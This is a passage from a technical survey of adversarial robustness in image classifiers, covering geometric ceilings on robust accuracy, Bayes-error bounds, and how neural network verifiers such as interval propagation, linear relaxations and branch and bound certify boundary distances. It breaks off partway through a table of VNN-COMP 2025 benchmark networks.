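None of this limits an adversary who searches for a perturbation. For the earlier classifier that averages all the pixel values, uniform noise of up to ε per value shifts the average by a standard deviation of only ε/96. An input therefore passes at a 1% tolerance if its average is more than about ε/41 from the threshold. If the average is only just past that distance, an adversary can change the prediction by shifting every value by about ε/41. Similarly, the noise-trained network in the table passes on 94.9% of the images it classifies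 correctly but has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) proves that a classifier with the best possible probabilistic robustness resists every perturbation within some smaller distance. Such a classifier gives each input the most common label among its noisy copies. An input and a slightly shifted version of it share most of their noisy copies, so a small enough shift can't change the most common label. Randomized smoothing uses the same idea to certify robustness.

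When the input has many dimensions, that distance is tiny. For uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value and a tolerance of 10%, the overlap argument guarantees resistance to every L∞ perturbation of up to about 0.00001, roughly 1/3000 of the noise limit. Zhang and Sun cite an accuracy loss of about 5% for probabilistic robustness at this tolerance, compared with about 35% for training that produces certificates.

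## What do geometric limits on any classifier say, and do real images obey them?

If no classifier could achieve high robust accuracy on photographs, a low certified accuracy might reflect the data rather than a weak certificate. Most of the known limits on robust accuracy rest on one geometric fact about high-dimensional space, and several groups have tried to measure how far it applies to images.

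### Why a few errors lie close to almost every point

An isoperimetric inequality limits how small a set's boundary can be, given the set's size. In the classical form, a ball has the smallest surface of all solids with the same volume. For perturbations, the useful form concerns growth. Let A_ε be the set of all points within ε of a set A. If the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and A holds a share Φ(a) of them, then

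share of the data in A_ε ≥ Φ(a + ε)

Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. Equality holds when A is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. If A is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, A_ε contains every input that an adversary with budget ε can push into an error. The inequality therefore caps robust accuracy, provided the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

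On a sphere, the set that grows least is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the points of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and all its errors lie in one cap, which is the best arrangement for robustness. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. When d is large, each coordinate closely follows a bell curve with that standard deviation. The cap is then the set of points whose first coordinate is above 2.33/√d, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. Half of all points have a first coordinate above zero, and they all lie within about 2.33/√d of the cap.

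In three dimensions, a 1% cap is a small disc around the pole, and half of the sphere is more than 1.26 away from it. In 500 dimensions, half of the sphere is within 0.104 of the cap, and in 3,072 dimensions within 0.042, although two random points are still about 1.41 apart. Mathematicians call this crowding concentration of measure. Any other arrangement of the errors puts at least as many points within reach, so for an error rate of Φ(−t), approximately:

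robust accuracy at ε ≤ Φ(t − ε√d)

With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the ceiling is 54% at ε = 0.1 and 1.6% at ε = 0.2.

### Errors on spheres and in bit strings

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this argument on two classes of points that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions. They proved that, for a fixed error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√d.

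They then trained 60 networks of three designs in 500 dimensions. Whenever a network made enough errors for them to measure its error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the theorem allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters showed much the same relation between error rate and distance as a far simpler one.

Another network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance of about 0.23, so this network was somewhat less robust than the geometry permits. To double the average distance the geometry permits, a classifier with a 1% error rate would have to cut that rate to about two in a million.

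This ceiling does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a small network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million examples, it learned a boundary that separates the spheres perfectly. With one million examples, it still made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, but its ellipsoid was wrong along most of its 500 axes. In a third run, they started from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again.

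The same reasoning gives the constant in Diochnos and colleagues' √n result for uniformly random strings of n bits. The number of ones has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. The error set that grows least contains the strings with the fewest ones. If it holds 1% of all strings, its edge is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or about 1.17√n ones short of half. Flipping that many bits can push half of all strings into the error set, and flipping twice as many can push 99% into it. For strings of 10,000 bits, that means 117 and 234 flips. The constant 1.17 holds for long strings, and Diochnos and colleagues prove a limit of 1.52√n for every length.

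They count a perturbation as successful only if the classifier gives the wrong answer for the perturbed string. Some of their learning algorithms had to discover which bits must all equal 1 for a string to belong to a class, and in some cases the algorithms recovered the rule exactly. No perturbation can then cause an error, because if flipping a few bits changes the prediction, it also changes the true class.

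### Ceilings that apply even to a perfect classifier

Other theorems cover any change of prediction, so they also apply to classifiers that make no errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved one for data in the unit cube in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018). Applying Φ to each coordinate of a point drawn from the bell-curve distribution gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube. This map shrinks every distance to at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, of its original length, so a step of ε in the cube corresponds to a step of at least 2.5ε in the bell-curve space. The isoperimetric inequality therefore holds in the cube with 2.5ε in place of ε.

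Suppose a class's decision region fills at most half of the cube, and the density of that class's data is nowhere more than U times the uniform density. Then:

share of the class that is correctly classified and farther than ε from the boundary ≤ U × Φ(−2.5ε)

The dimension does not appear in this formula. The simplified formula in the paper's theorem has an exponent twice as large as it should be, so it overstates how many inputs are vulnerable. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and the ceiling is 21% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 1.2% at a budget of 1.

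The formula also holds for L∞, because an L∞ budget of ε allows every change whose L2 length is at most ε. At 8/255, the ceiling for two such classes is 93.7%. The earlier classifier that checks a single pixel also has a robust accuracy of 93.7%, so the ceiling is practically tight there, but the classifier that averages all the pixels falls far below it. More classes lower the ceiling. With 1,000 equal regions, each filled evenly, the full version of the formula gives a ceiling of 76.5% at the same budget.

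Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for an adversary who may change only k of the n coordinates, but by any amount. The share of inputs safe from this adversary is at most 2U × exp(−k²/n). If two classes each evenly fill half of a 3,072-dimensional cube, changing 100 coordinates is enough to fool the classifier on at least 85% of inputs.

The ceiling is weak for real images because U is enormous. For the seed photographs discussed earlier, U is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, so the formula gives no limit until the L2 budget reaches about 28, half the cube's diagonal.

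High resolution alone does not lower the ceiling either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. Any classifier for the large images also works on the small ones after enlarging them, and any classifier for the small images works on the large ones after averaging each block. Enlarging multiplies the L2 length of a perturbation by b, and averaging divides it by at least b. The ceiling for the original digits at budget ε is therefore the same as the ceiling for the enlarged digits at budget bε. The L2 length of the images themselves also grows by a factor of b.

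In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinarily trained networks became much more fragile as the resolution of the digit images increased. Adversarially trained networks instead matched the theorem, tolerating twice the perturbation when the resolution doubled. CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile than networks for 56-by-56 digits, although the images have almost the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U. They suspected that the adversarially trained digit networks were close to the limit on robustness.

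*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* replaces the density cap with a generative model, a function that turns a vector of bell-curve random numbers (the latent vector) into an image. The model must be smooth, in the sense that moving the latent vector by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most some length L. A perturbation that crosses a decision boundary in latent space then crosses it in image space too, at a distance at most L times as great. For K equally likely classes, the isoperimetric inequality gives

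share of inputs with boundary distance above η ≤ K × Φ(−a − η/L)

where a is the point that a share 1/K of the bell curve exceeds. The table evaluates this formula.

| Number of classes | Largest possible share beyond 0.5L | Beyond L | Beyond 2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 32% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 37% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 2.2% | 0.02% |

The formula is exact for two equal classes separated by a flat boundary in latent space, if the image always changes by exactly L times the latent distance. Far more inputs lie close to a boundary if the classes form a chequerboard of unit cubes instead. With 100 latent dimensions, at most 0.6% of inputs are more than a latent distance of 0.05 from a chequerboard boundary, compared with 96% for a flat boundary through the centre.

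The perturbed images in this proof are images that the model can generate. Letting the adversary make any change at all lowers the ceiling by at most a factor of two, because any classifier can be modified to give each input the label of the nearest image the model can generate. If a perturbation of length r changes the modified classifier's prediction for a generated image, then the generated image nearest to the perturbed one has the new label and is at most r from the perturbed image. It is therefore at most 2r from the original, so the distance to a label change among generated images is at most 2r.

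The correct labelling is also a classifier, so the ceiling applies to it too. If most inputs lie within 2L of a boundary under every labelling, they lie that close to a true change of class. The paper therefore concludes that if people resist small perturbations, no smooth generative model with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images.

The paper compared the formula with trained networks, using a generative model with a 100-dimensional latent space. For CIFAR-10, the formula implies that at least a quarter of images are no farther from a decision boundary than 10% of a typical image's length. The measured distance for an adversarially trained network was 0.2%, or 0.83% when the perturbed image had to come from the generative model. For photographs of house numbers, the upper bound was 36%, and the measured distance for the most robust network was 1.4%. The gap was much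 smaller in latent space, where the upper bound was 1.6% and measured distances were between 0.25% and 0.66%. Much of the gap in image space therefore seems to come from the smoothness estimate, which has to allow for the directions in which the image changes fastest.

### Measuring concentration in image collections

In a first check on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits but lies far from the rest. They chose a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most, and its average L2 distance from a digit was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits does not force errors to be that close.

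The limit on robust accuracy depends on how little a set can grow. If a classifier has an error rate of at least α, its highest possible robust accuracy is one minus the smallest share of the data that A_ε can hold when A holds at least a share α. Nobody can search every set, but any such A that a search finds shows that the ceiling is at least one minus the share held by its A_ε. A search can therefore show room for improvement, but it cannot prove that the ceiling is low.

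Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a method for real data. For L∞, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, covered each cluster with a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They used few boxes, because then a set that grows slowly on the training images also does so on new ones. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if the numbers of boxes and images increase together, provided the search finds the best boxes each time. When they tried sets defined by a neural network, the results did not carry over to new images.

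On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues had an error of 12.7% on clean images and 52.96% under attack at 8/255. The search found an error set that held 14.22% of the test images and grew to only 29.21% when expanded by the same budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the figures were much closer, at 10.70% for the network under attack and 8.28% for the expanded set. This seemed to support the suspicion that digit networks were near their limit.

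Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) changed that impression in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, which replaced the boxes with a single half-space. A simple formula gives the distance from any image to a half-space, and a half-space is known to be the best set for some bell-curve data. Their method searches for a direction in which the images vary widely but the adversary can move them only a little. On artificial bell-curve data in 784 dimensions, where the true answer was 84.13%, it found a half-space that grew from half of the data to 84.18%. Every set the older method found grew to cover all of the data.

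The table gives the highest robust accuracy on test images that each search showed to be geometrically possible when clean error is about 1% on MNIST and 5–6% on the other datasets.

| Images and L∞ budget | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.9% | 93.7% |
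| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 71.2% | 92.7% |

With half-spaces, a budget of 8/255 adds only about one percentage point to the CIFAR-10 error. Concentration of measure therefore cannot explain why networks of the time lost about half their accuracy under attack. Both groups point out that a classifier with such an error set might be impossible to learn from examples, so training may not be able to reach the low error that the spread of the images permits.

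### Taking the labels into account

The searches ignore what the images depict. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) shows why this matters, using two classes that follow bell curves around different centres. The error set that grows least under perturbation is a half-space at the far end of one class, where every input is easy to classify. A real classifier would make its errors between the classes, where more of the data lie close to the errors.

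Their remedy is to require that the error set contain images people find ambiguous. Each image's score is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% of people say "cat", the official label, and 20% say "dog", the score is 0.5. The score is 0 if everyone chooses the official label and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label.

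The scores came from a dataset of human judgements on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans searched only for error sets with an average score of at least 0.17.

At 8/255 and a clean error of 8%, the estimated ceiling fell from about 90% without the labels to about 82% with them. The best network at the time reached 66%. A network that Salvatore and colleagues later examined has 71.07% accuracy under attack, 11 points below the estimate. The 82% is not a proven limit, because a better search could find a set that grows less, and an average score of 0.17 only roughly describes the errors that networks make.

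Zhang and Evans also let one adversarially trained network abstain on the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7. Its accuracy under attack on the remaining images rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, which implies that it had correctly classified only about 30 of the 200 excluded images under attack. Ambiguous images are thus much more vulnerable than others, but the most ambiguous ones are too few to account for much of the lost accuracy.

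### A ceiling from overlapping classes

When an input could belong to more than one class, even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use the Bayes error to derive an upper bound on robust accuracy. A classifier that is right for every perturbation within the budget is also right for a random one, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs. Random perturbation makes the classes overlap more, which raises the Bayes error. The bound also accounts for inputs near the boundaries between classes.

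Suppose two equally common classes follow one-dimensional normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Bayes error is 2.3%. Random shifts of up to 0.25 raise it to about 2.7%, but an adversary who chooses the worst shift of that size can push points near the boundary across it, which raises the lowest achievable error to 6.7%.

Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. They compare it with the best certified results, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and suggest that overlap between classes may explain the slow progress. The calculation depends on how the classes are distributed, which is unknown for real images and has to be estimated from a finite sample.

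One reason to doubt the 67.49% figure is that blurring alone cannot account for a loss of 32.5 points at the usual perturbation budgets. In the *PRBench* tests, an ordinary network correctly classified about 93% of CIFAR-10 images after random shifts of up to 0.03 per pixel value, which is close to 8/255. The Bayes error of the blurred images is therefore at most about 7%, and the rest of the loss must come from the estimate of how many images lie near a boundary.

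Attack results also suggest a higher ceiling. The derivation does not depend on how robustness is proved, so the 67.49% ceiling should apply to robust accuracy as well. The network with 71.07% accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255 exceeds it, and that network's robust accuracy is at least as high at 2/255, the other common budget for certified training on CIFAR-10. For the ceiling to hold at either budget, the attack must have missed successful perturbations for more than 3.5% of the test images. A certified accuracy above 67.49% at the same norm and budget would refute the ceiling.

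## How do network verifiers certify a boundary distance, and where do they lose precision?

A verifier is a program that calculates a boundary distance rather than assuming one. Given one trained network and one input, it finds a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

### Dividing the score gap by a Lipschitz constant

A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Let c be the predicted class and j any other class. The prediction cannot switch to j while the score gap g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is positive.

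A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the gap can change: moving the input by a distance t changes g by at most Lt. After a perturbation δ, the gap is therefore at least g(x) − L‖δ‖, which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L. Taking the weakest case over all the other classes gives the certificate:

boundary distance ≥ minimum over j of (score gap to class j) / (Lipschitz constant of that gap)

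The smallest valid constant is the largest size of the score gap's gradient. Size means the gradient's ordinary length for an L2 budget, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an L∞ budget, because an L∞ adversary can change every coordinate by the full budget at once. If the score gap is the earlier linear rule 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the constant is 5 for L2 and 7 for L∞. At the point (2, 5), the gap is 14, and the certificate gives 14/5 = 2.8 for L2 and 14/7 = 2 for L∞, which are the exact distances.

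Most work on verification concerns networks whose neurons apply the function relu(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A tiny example has one input x, two such neurons and the output

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Here y equals |x|. Let the score gap be 1.5 − y. At x = 0 the gap is 1.5 and its steepest slope is 1, so dividing the gap by the slope certifies a distance of 1.5, which is the true distance to the boundary.

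Finding the steepest slope of a large network is hard. It is easier to multiply the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch any change to its input. In the example, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches a change by √2. The second layer adds the pair together, which can also stretch a change by √2. The product is 2, so the certified distance falls to 0.75. But one of the two neurons always outputs zero, so a change in x alters y by no more than the same amount. The product overestimates the slope because it takes the worst case of each layer separately.

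The overestimates multiply as the number of layers grows. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared the product of norms with attacks on MNIST networks that had 1,024 neurons per layer. The product certified average L∞ distances of 0.0026, 0.00007 and 0.00001 for two, three and four layers, while the attacks needed perturbations between 0.13 and 0.15.

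Even the exact constant can make the certificate too small if it has to hold everywhere. Suppose the gap in the example falls with a slope of 9 instead of 1 once x passes 5. The global constant is then 9 and the certificate at x = 0 shrinks to 0.17, although the boundary is still 1.5 away. A local constant only has to hold within a ball of some radius R around the input, and the certified distance becomes the smaller of R and the gap divided by the local constant. With R = 2, the local constant is 1 and the certificate is 1.5 again. A smaller ball may exclude steep slopes, but the certificate can't exceed R.

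Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lip method computes a guaranteed upper limit on the local constant. It finds which neurons could be either on or off within the ball, then chooses, for each input coordinate, the on-off pattern that makes that entry of the gradient largest. For the two-neuron network, this gives the exact constant of 1. In a larger network, the worst pattern for one pixel usually conflicts with the worst pattern for another, so the limit is too high and the certified distance is too short.

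The CLEVER score in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* only estimates the local constant, so it is not a certificate. It samples gradients at random points in the ball and applies extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. This method is fast enough for ImageNet networks, but it can miss steep regions. Suppose the gap in the example drops by an extra 1 between x = 0.50 and x = 0.51, which puts the boundary at about 0.51. If CLEVER draws 100 random points between −1.5 and 1.5, there is a 72% chance that none of them lands there. Every sampled slope is then 1, and the estimated distance is 1.5, about three times the true one.

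The estimate can still be cautious on average. For a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues report an average CLEVER score of 0.043, compared with an exact average distance of 0.078 and a best certified figure of 0.032. However, a cautious average doesn't guarantee that the score for any particular image is below that image's exact distance.

### Interval bound propagation

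Another way to certify an input is to choose a budget ε and apply interval bound propagation, the range-tracking method from the earlier memory example, to every neuron. Tang (2022) sets out the steps in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*. The verifier computes the upper limit of a weighted sum from the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights, and does the reverse for the lower limit. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both limits. If every score gap ends up with a positive lower limit, the verifier certifies the input at ε.

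For the two-neuron network at x = 0 with ε = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

- x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
- relu(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does relu(−x).
- Their sum y lies in [0, 2].

The true maximum of y is 1, but the verifier's upper limit is 2. It computes each neuron's range exactly, then adds the two maximums, even though relu(x) equals 1 only at x = 1 and relu(−x) equals 1 only at x = −1. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x with opposite signs. The lower limit of the score gap is therefore 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the verifier cannot certify a budget of 1, although the true gap never falls below 0.5. For a general ε, the upper limit of y is 2ε, so intervals can certify only budgets below 0.75, half the boundary distance.

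Such errors can compound quickly. Suppose a layer turns the pair (p, q) into ((p + q)/√2, (p − q)/√2), and large biases keep every value positive so that the ReLUs change nothing. Two of these layers in a row return the original pair, apart from a constant shift, so each number's true range is as wide as before. But the verifier's intervals widen by a factor of √2 at each layer, because it doesn't track how the two numbers are related. After 20 layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

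### The triangle relaxation

A verifier can keep track of these dependencies by storing the limits as formulas in x. Suppose the input z to a ReLU can range from l to u. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and causes no error. Otherwise it is unstable, and its graph has a corner at zero. The smallest convex shape that contains this graph is a triangle, with three sides:

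relu(z) ≥ 0, relu(z) ≥ z, relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons. The upper sides of the triangles are

relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. For a general ε, the same steps give y ≤ ε, so the triangle relaxation certifies every budget below 1.5.

In a deep network, the verifier starts from the score gap and works backwards. It replaces each unstable neuron in the last hidden layer with a straight line that bounds it from above or below, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight. This gives a lower bound on the gap that is linear in the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the replacement until the bound is linear in the input. The bound's lowest value within the perturbation budget is its value at the unperturbed input minus ε times the size of its coefficients.

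Methods differ in the lines they use. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin adds a lower line parallel to the triangle's upper side, which makes a parallelogram. The later CROWN method picks the lower line's slope separately for each neuron, and any slope between 0 and 1 is sound. Linear programming can use both of the triangle's lower sides, but it is much slower. Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin's certified distances were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, and that their methods ran between 33 and 14,000 times faster.

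The triangle was exact for y, but it isn't always. Take two inputs that each range over [−1, 1] and the function

h = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is 2, but interval bounds give 4. Each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper sides of the triangles are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Their sum is x₁ + 2, which has a maximum of 3.

At the point (1, 0), for example, both ReLUs have an input of 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5. That value comes from blending the ReLU's outputs at inputs 2 and −2 in proportions of three to one. The first ReLU's input is 2 only when x₁ = 1 and −2 only when x₁ = −1, so the same blend of network inputs has x₁ = 0.5, not 1. Each triangle is the best possible for its own neuron, but it doesn't account for what the blend implies for the rest of the network.

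### How the error grows with depth

For an unstable neuron whose input ranges over [−r, r], the vertical gap between Fast-Lin's two lines is r/2, so a loose range in one layer widens the parallelograms in the next. A loose range can also make a neuron look unstable when it is always on or always off. Tang uses these gaps to bound the total error, and concludes that the tightness of linear methods can depend heavily on the trained network's weights.

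The table shows this effect in Weng and colleagues' results. It gives average L∞ distances over 100 test images, counting a perturbation only if it makes the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. The MNIST networks have 1,024 neurons per layer and the CIFAR-10 networks have 2,048.

| Network | Certified by Fast-Lip | Certified by Fast-Lin | Found by attack | Attack distance divided by Fast-Lin distance |
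|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | 0.019 | 21 |

As MNIST networks go from two layers to four, the distance found by attack hardly changes, while the certified distance drops to about a quarter of its two-layer value. The ratio of attack distance to certified distance somewhat overstates the verifier's error, because an attack can miss the nearest boundary. On networks with 20 neurons per layer, where an exact verifier could finish, the true distance was 2.5 times the distance Fast-Lin certified for two layers and 3.0 times for three.

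### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

By 2019 there were many verifiers of this kind, each slightly more precise than the last. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the limit of these gains in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that the existing methods based on linear programming all belong to one family. The most precise member of that family uses the best convex shape for each neuron separately, which for a ReLU is a triangle.

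Some verifiers work with the dual problem, which replaces the constraints linking one layer to the next with penalties. One version applies the penalties to the original network without first relaxing its neurons. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLUs and most other common activation functions, the best bound this version can reach is no tighter than the best bound with relaxed neurons.

A verifier needs the range of every neuron, which the usual fast methods estimate roughly. To compute the limit itself, Salman and colleagues instead solved two linear programs for each neuron, one for each end of its range, and then another for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

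The networks included one with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, one with two hidden layers of 100, and several convolutional networks of different widths and depths. Some were trained in the ordinary way, some adversarially, and some to minimise a relaxed bound of the same family.

One experiment measured the largest L∞ distance that each method could certify on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, a gradient attack found distances 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times as large for networks trained on the relaxed bound. On CIFAR-10, the attack distances were 1.5 to 2 times as large for all the networks. The optimal relaxation improved only slightly on the fast method it was meant to surpass.

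Ten images is a small sample, and part of the gap could come from the attack. The other experiment, on MNIST test accuracy, largely resolves these doubts because it also used an exact verifier. For the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers and a budget of 0.1, the fast method certified 28.7% of images, the optimal relaxation 38.4%, and the exact verifier, with an hour per image, 65.6%. At least 27 points of the shortfall must therefore come from treating neurons one at a time, regardless of the attack's strength. For a network trained on the relaxed bound, the optimal relaxation came within three points of the exact result at the same budget.

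The barrier applies only to relaxations that handle each neuron separately. Semidefinite relaxations also constrain products of neuron values, so they can retain some of the dependencies that triangle relaxations lose, but they usually take more computation. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) combines this idea with fast bound propagation. Its relaxation does no case splitting, yet on the paper's benchmarks it outperformed two of the strongest methods that do, which were limited to 150 seconds per input.

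### Splitting the problem until the answer is exact

An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" however long it runs. A complete verifier will eventually find either a proof or a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier, whose results on digit classifiers appeared earlier, does this by mixed-integer programming. Each unstable ReLU, with input z and output y, gets an extra variable a that must be either 0 or 1:

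y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These inequalities force y to be 0 if a = 0 and to equal z if a = 1, so they describe the ReLU exactly when a is restricted to those two values. If a can be anything between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle instead, as Tjeng and colleagues note. So the solver can start from the triangle relaxation and remove its error by fixing the variables at 0 or 1, one after another.

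Branch and bound applies the same principle more generally. The verifier first tries to certify the input with a fast relaxation. If that fails, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of one input feature or by treating an unstable neuron as on in one case and off in the other. It drops any case it can certify and splits the rest again. The search stops if it finds a counterexample.

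For example, suppose a verifier needs to prove that h never exceeds 2.5. The triangle relaxation only gives a limit of 3. Splitting on whether x₁ + x₂ is positive doesn't help by itself, because in the positive case the first ReLU is exact but the triangle for the second still allows a total of 3 at (1, 1). If the verifier also splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂, every ReLU is either on or off in each of the four cases. h then equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, and none of these exceeds 2. Splitting the range of x₂ at zero instead lowers the limit from 3 to 2.67 in both halves, so the verifier would need to split further.

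Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear within each case, and linear programming gives the exact answer. Branch and bound can therefore, in principle, close the gap between the certified and true boundary distances, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

Fast bounds also need adapting before they benefit from a split. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural networks that control physical systems, explains that ordinary bound propagation treats each neuron independently, so the condition that one neuron is on may not tighten the limits on the others. The β-CROWN method solves this by adding the condition to the calculation as a penalty. It adjusts the penalty's weight and the slopes of the lower lines together to make the bound as tight as it can.

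### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input represents a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression x − relu(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a network can detect any input between those two values. The condition "A or B or not C" holds exactly when relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is zero. By adding up such terms, a network can test whether an input satisfies a whole list of conditions. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input passes the test could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. These puzzles are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

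Even an approximate distance can be hard to compute. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always certify an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates) within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be far easier to certify.

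Tjeng and colleagues found that the total number of neurons predicts the difficulty poorly. The difficulty depends more on how many neurons are unstable within the budget and how many wrong classes the verifier can rule out early. The table shows averages for three convolutional MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
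| Small, trained on a relaxed bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Small, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Large, trained on a relaxed bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |

The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as the adversarially trained one but takes a third of the time to verify. For the first network, 121 unstable neurons could produce about 3 × 10³⁶ cases, but the solver explored fewer than two on average because the relaxation had already settled most images. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs.

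### What a timeout does to the reported figure

In practice, evaluators set a time limit for each input. If the verifier reaches the limit, the input counts as not certified, so the certified accuracy is still a valid lower bound. But it also depends on the computer and the time limit, so a longer limit can raise it without any change to the classifier.

In Salman and colleagues' test of the adversarially trained network, the exact verifier certified 65.6% of images and found that 16.3% were vulnerable or already misclassified. It ran out of time on the remaining 18.1%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 65.6% to 83.7%, a range that readers cannot see if a paper reports only the certified figure. For the same design with ordinary training and a perturbation budget of 0.05, about 41% of images were undecided after an hour each.

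A complete verifier with a time limit can fail to certify inputs that an incomplete one certifies. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier timed out on 372 test images that an earlier semidefinite method had certified.

### Current verifiers and the networks they handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems with equally priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes seven tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In the main track, α,β-CROWN completed 1,493 proofs and found 1,082 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on its combination of methods. Bright, an entrant described in *The 7th International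 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), uses the same combination.

The 2025 problems give an idea of the sizes involved.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
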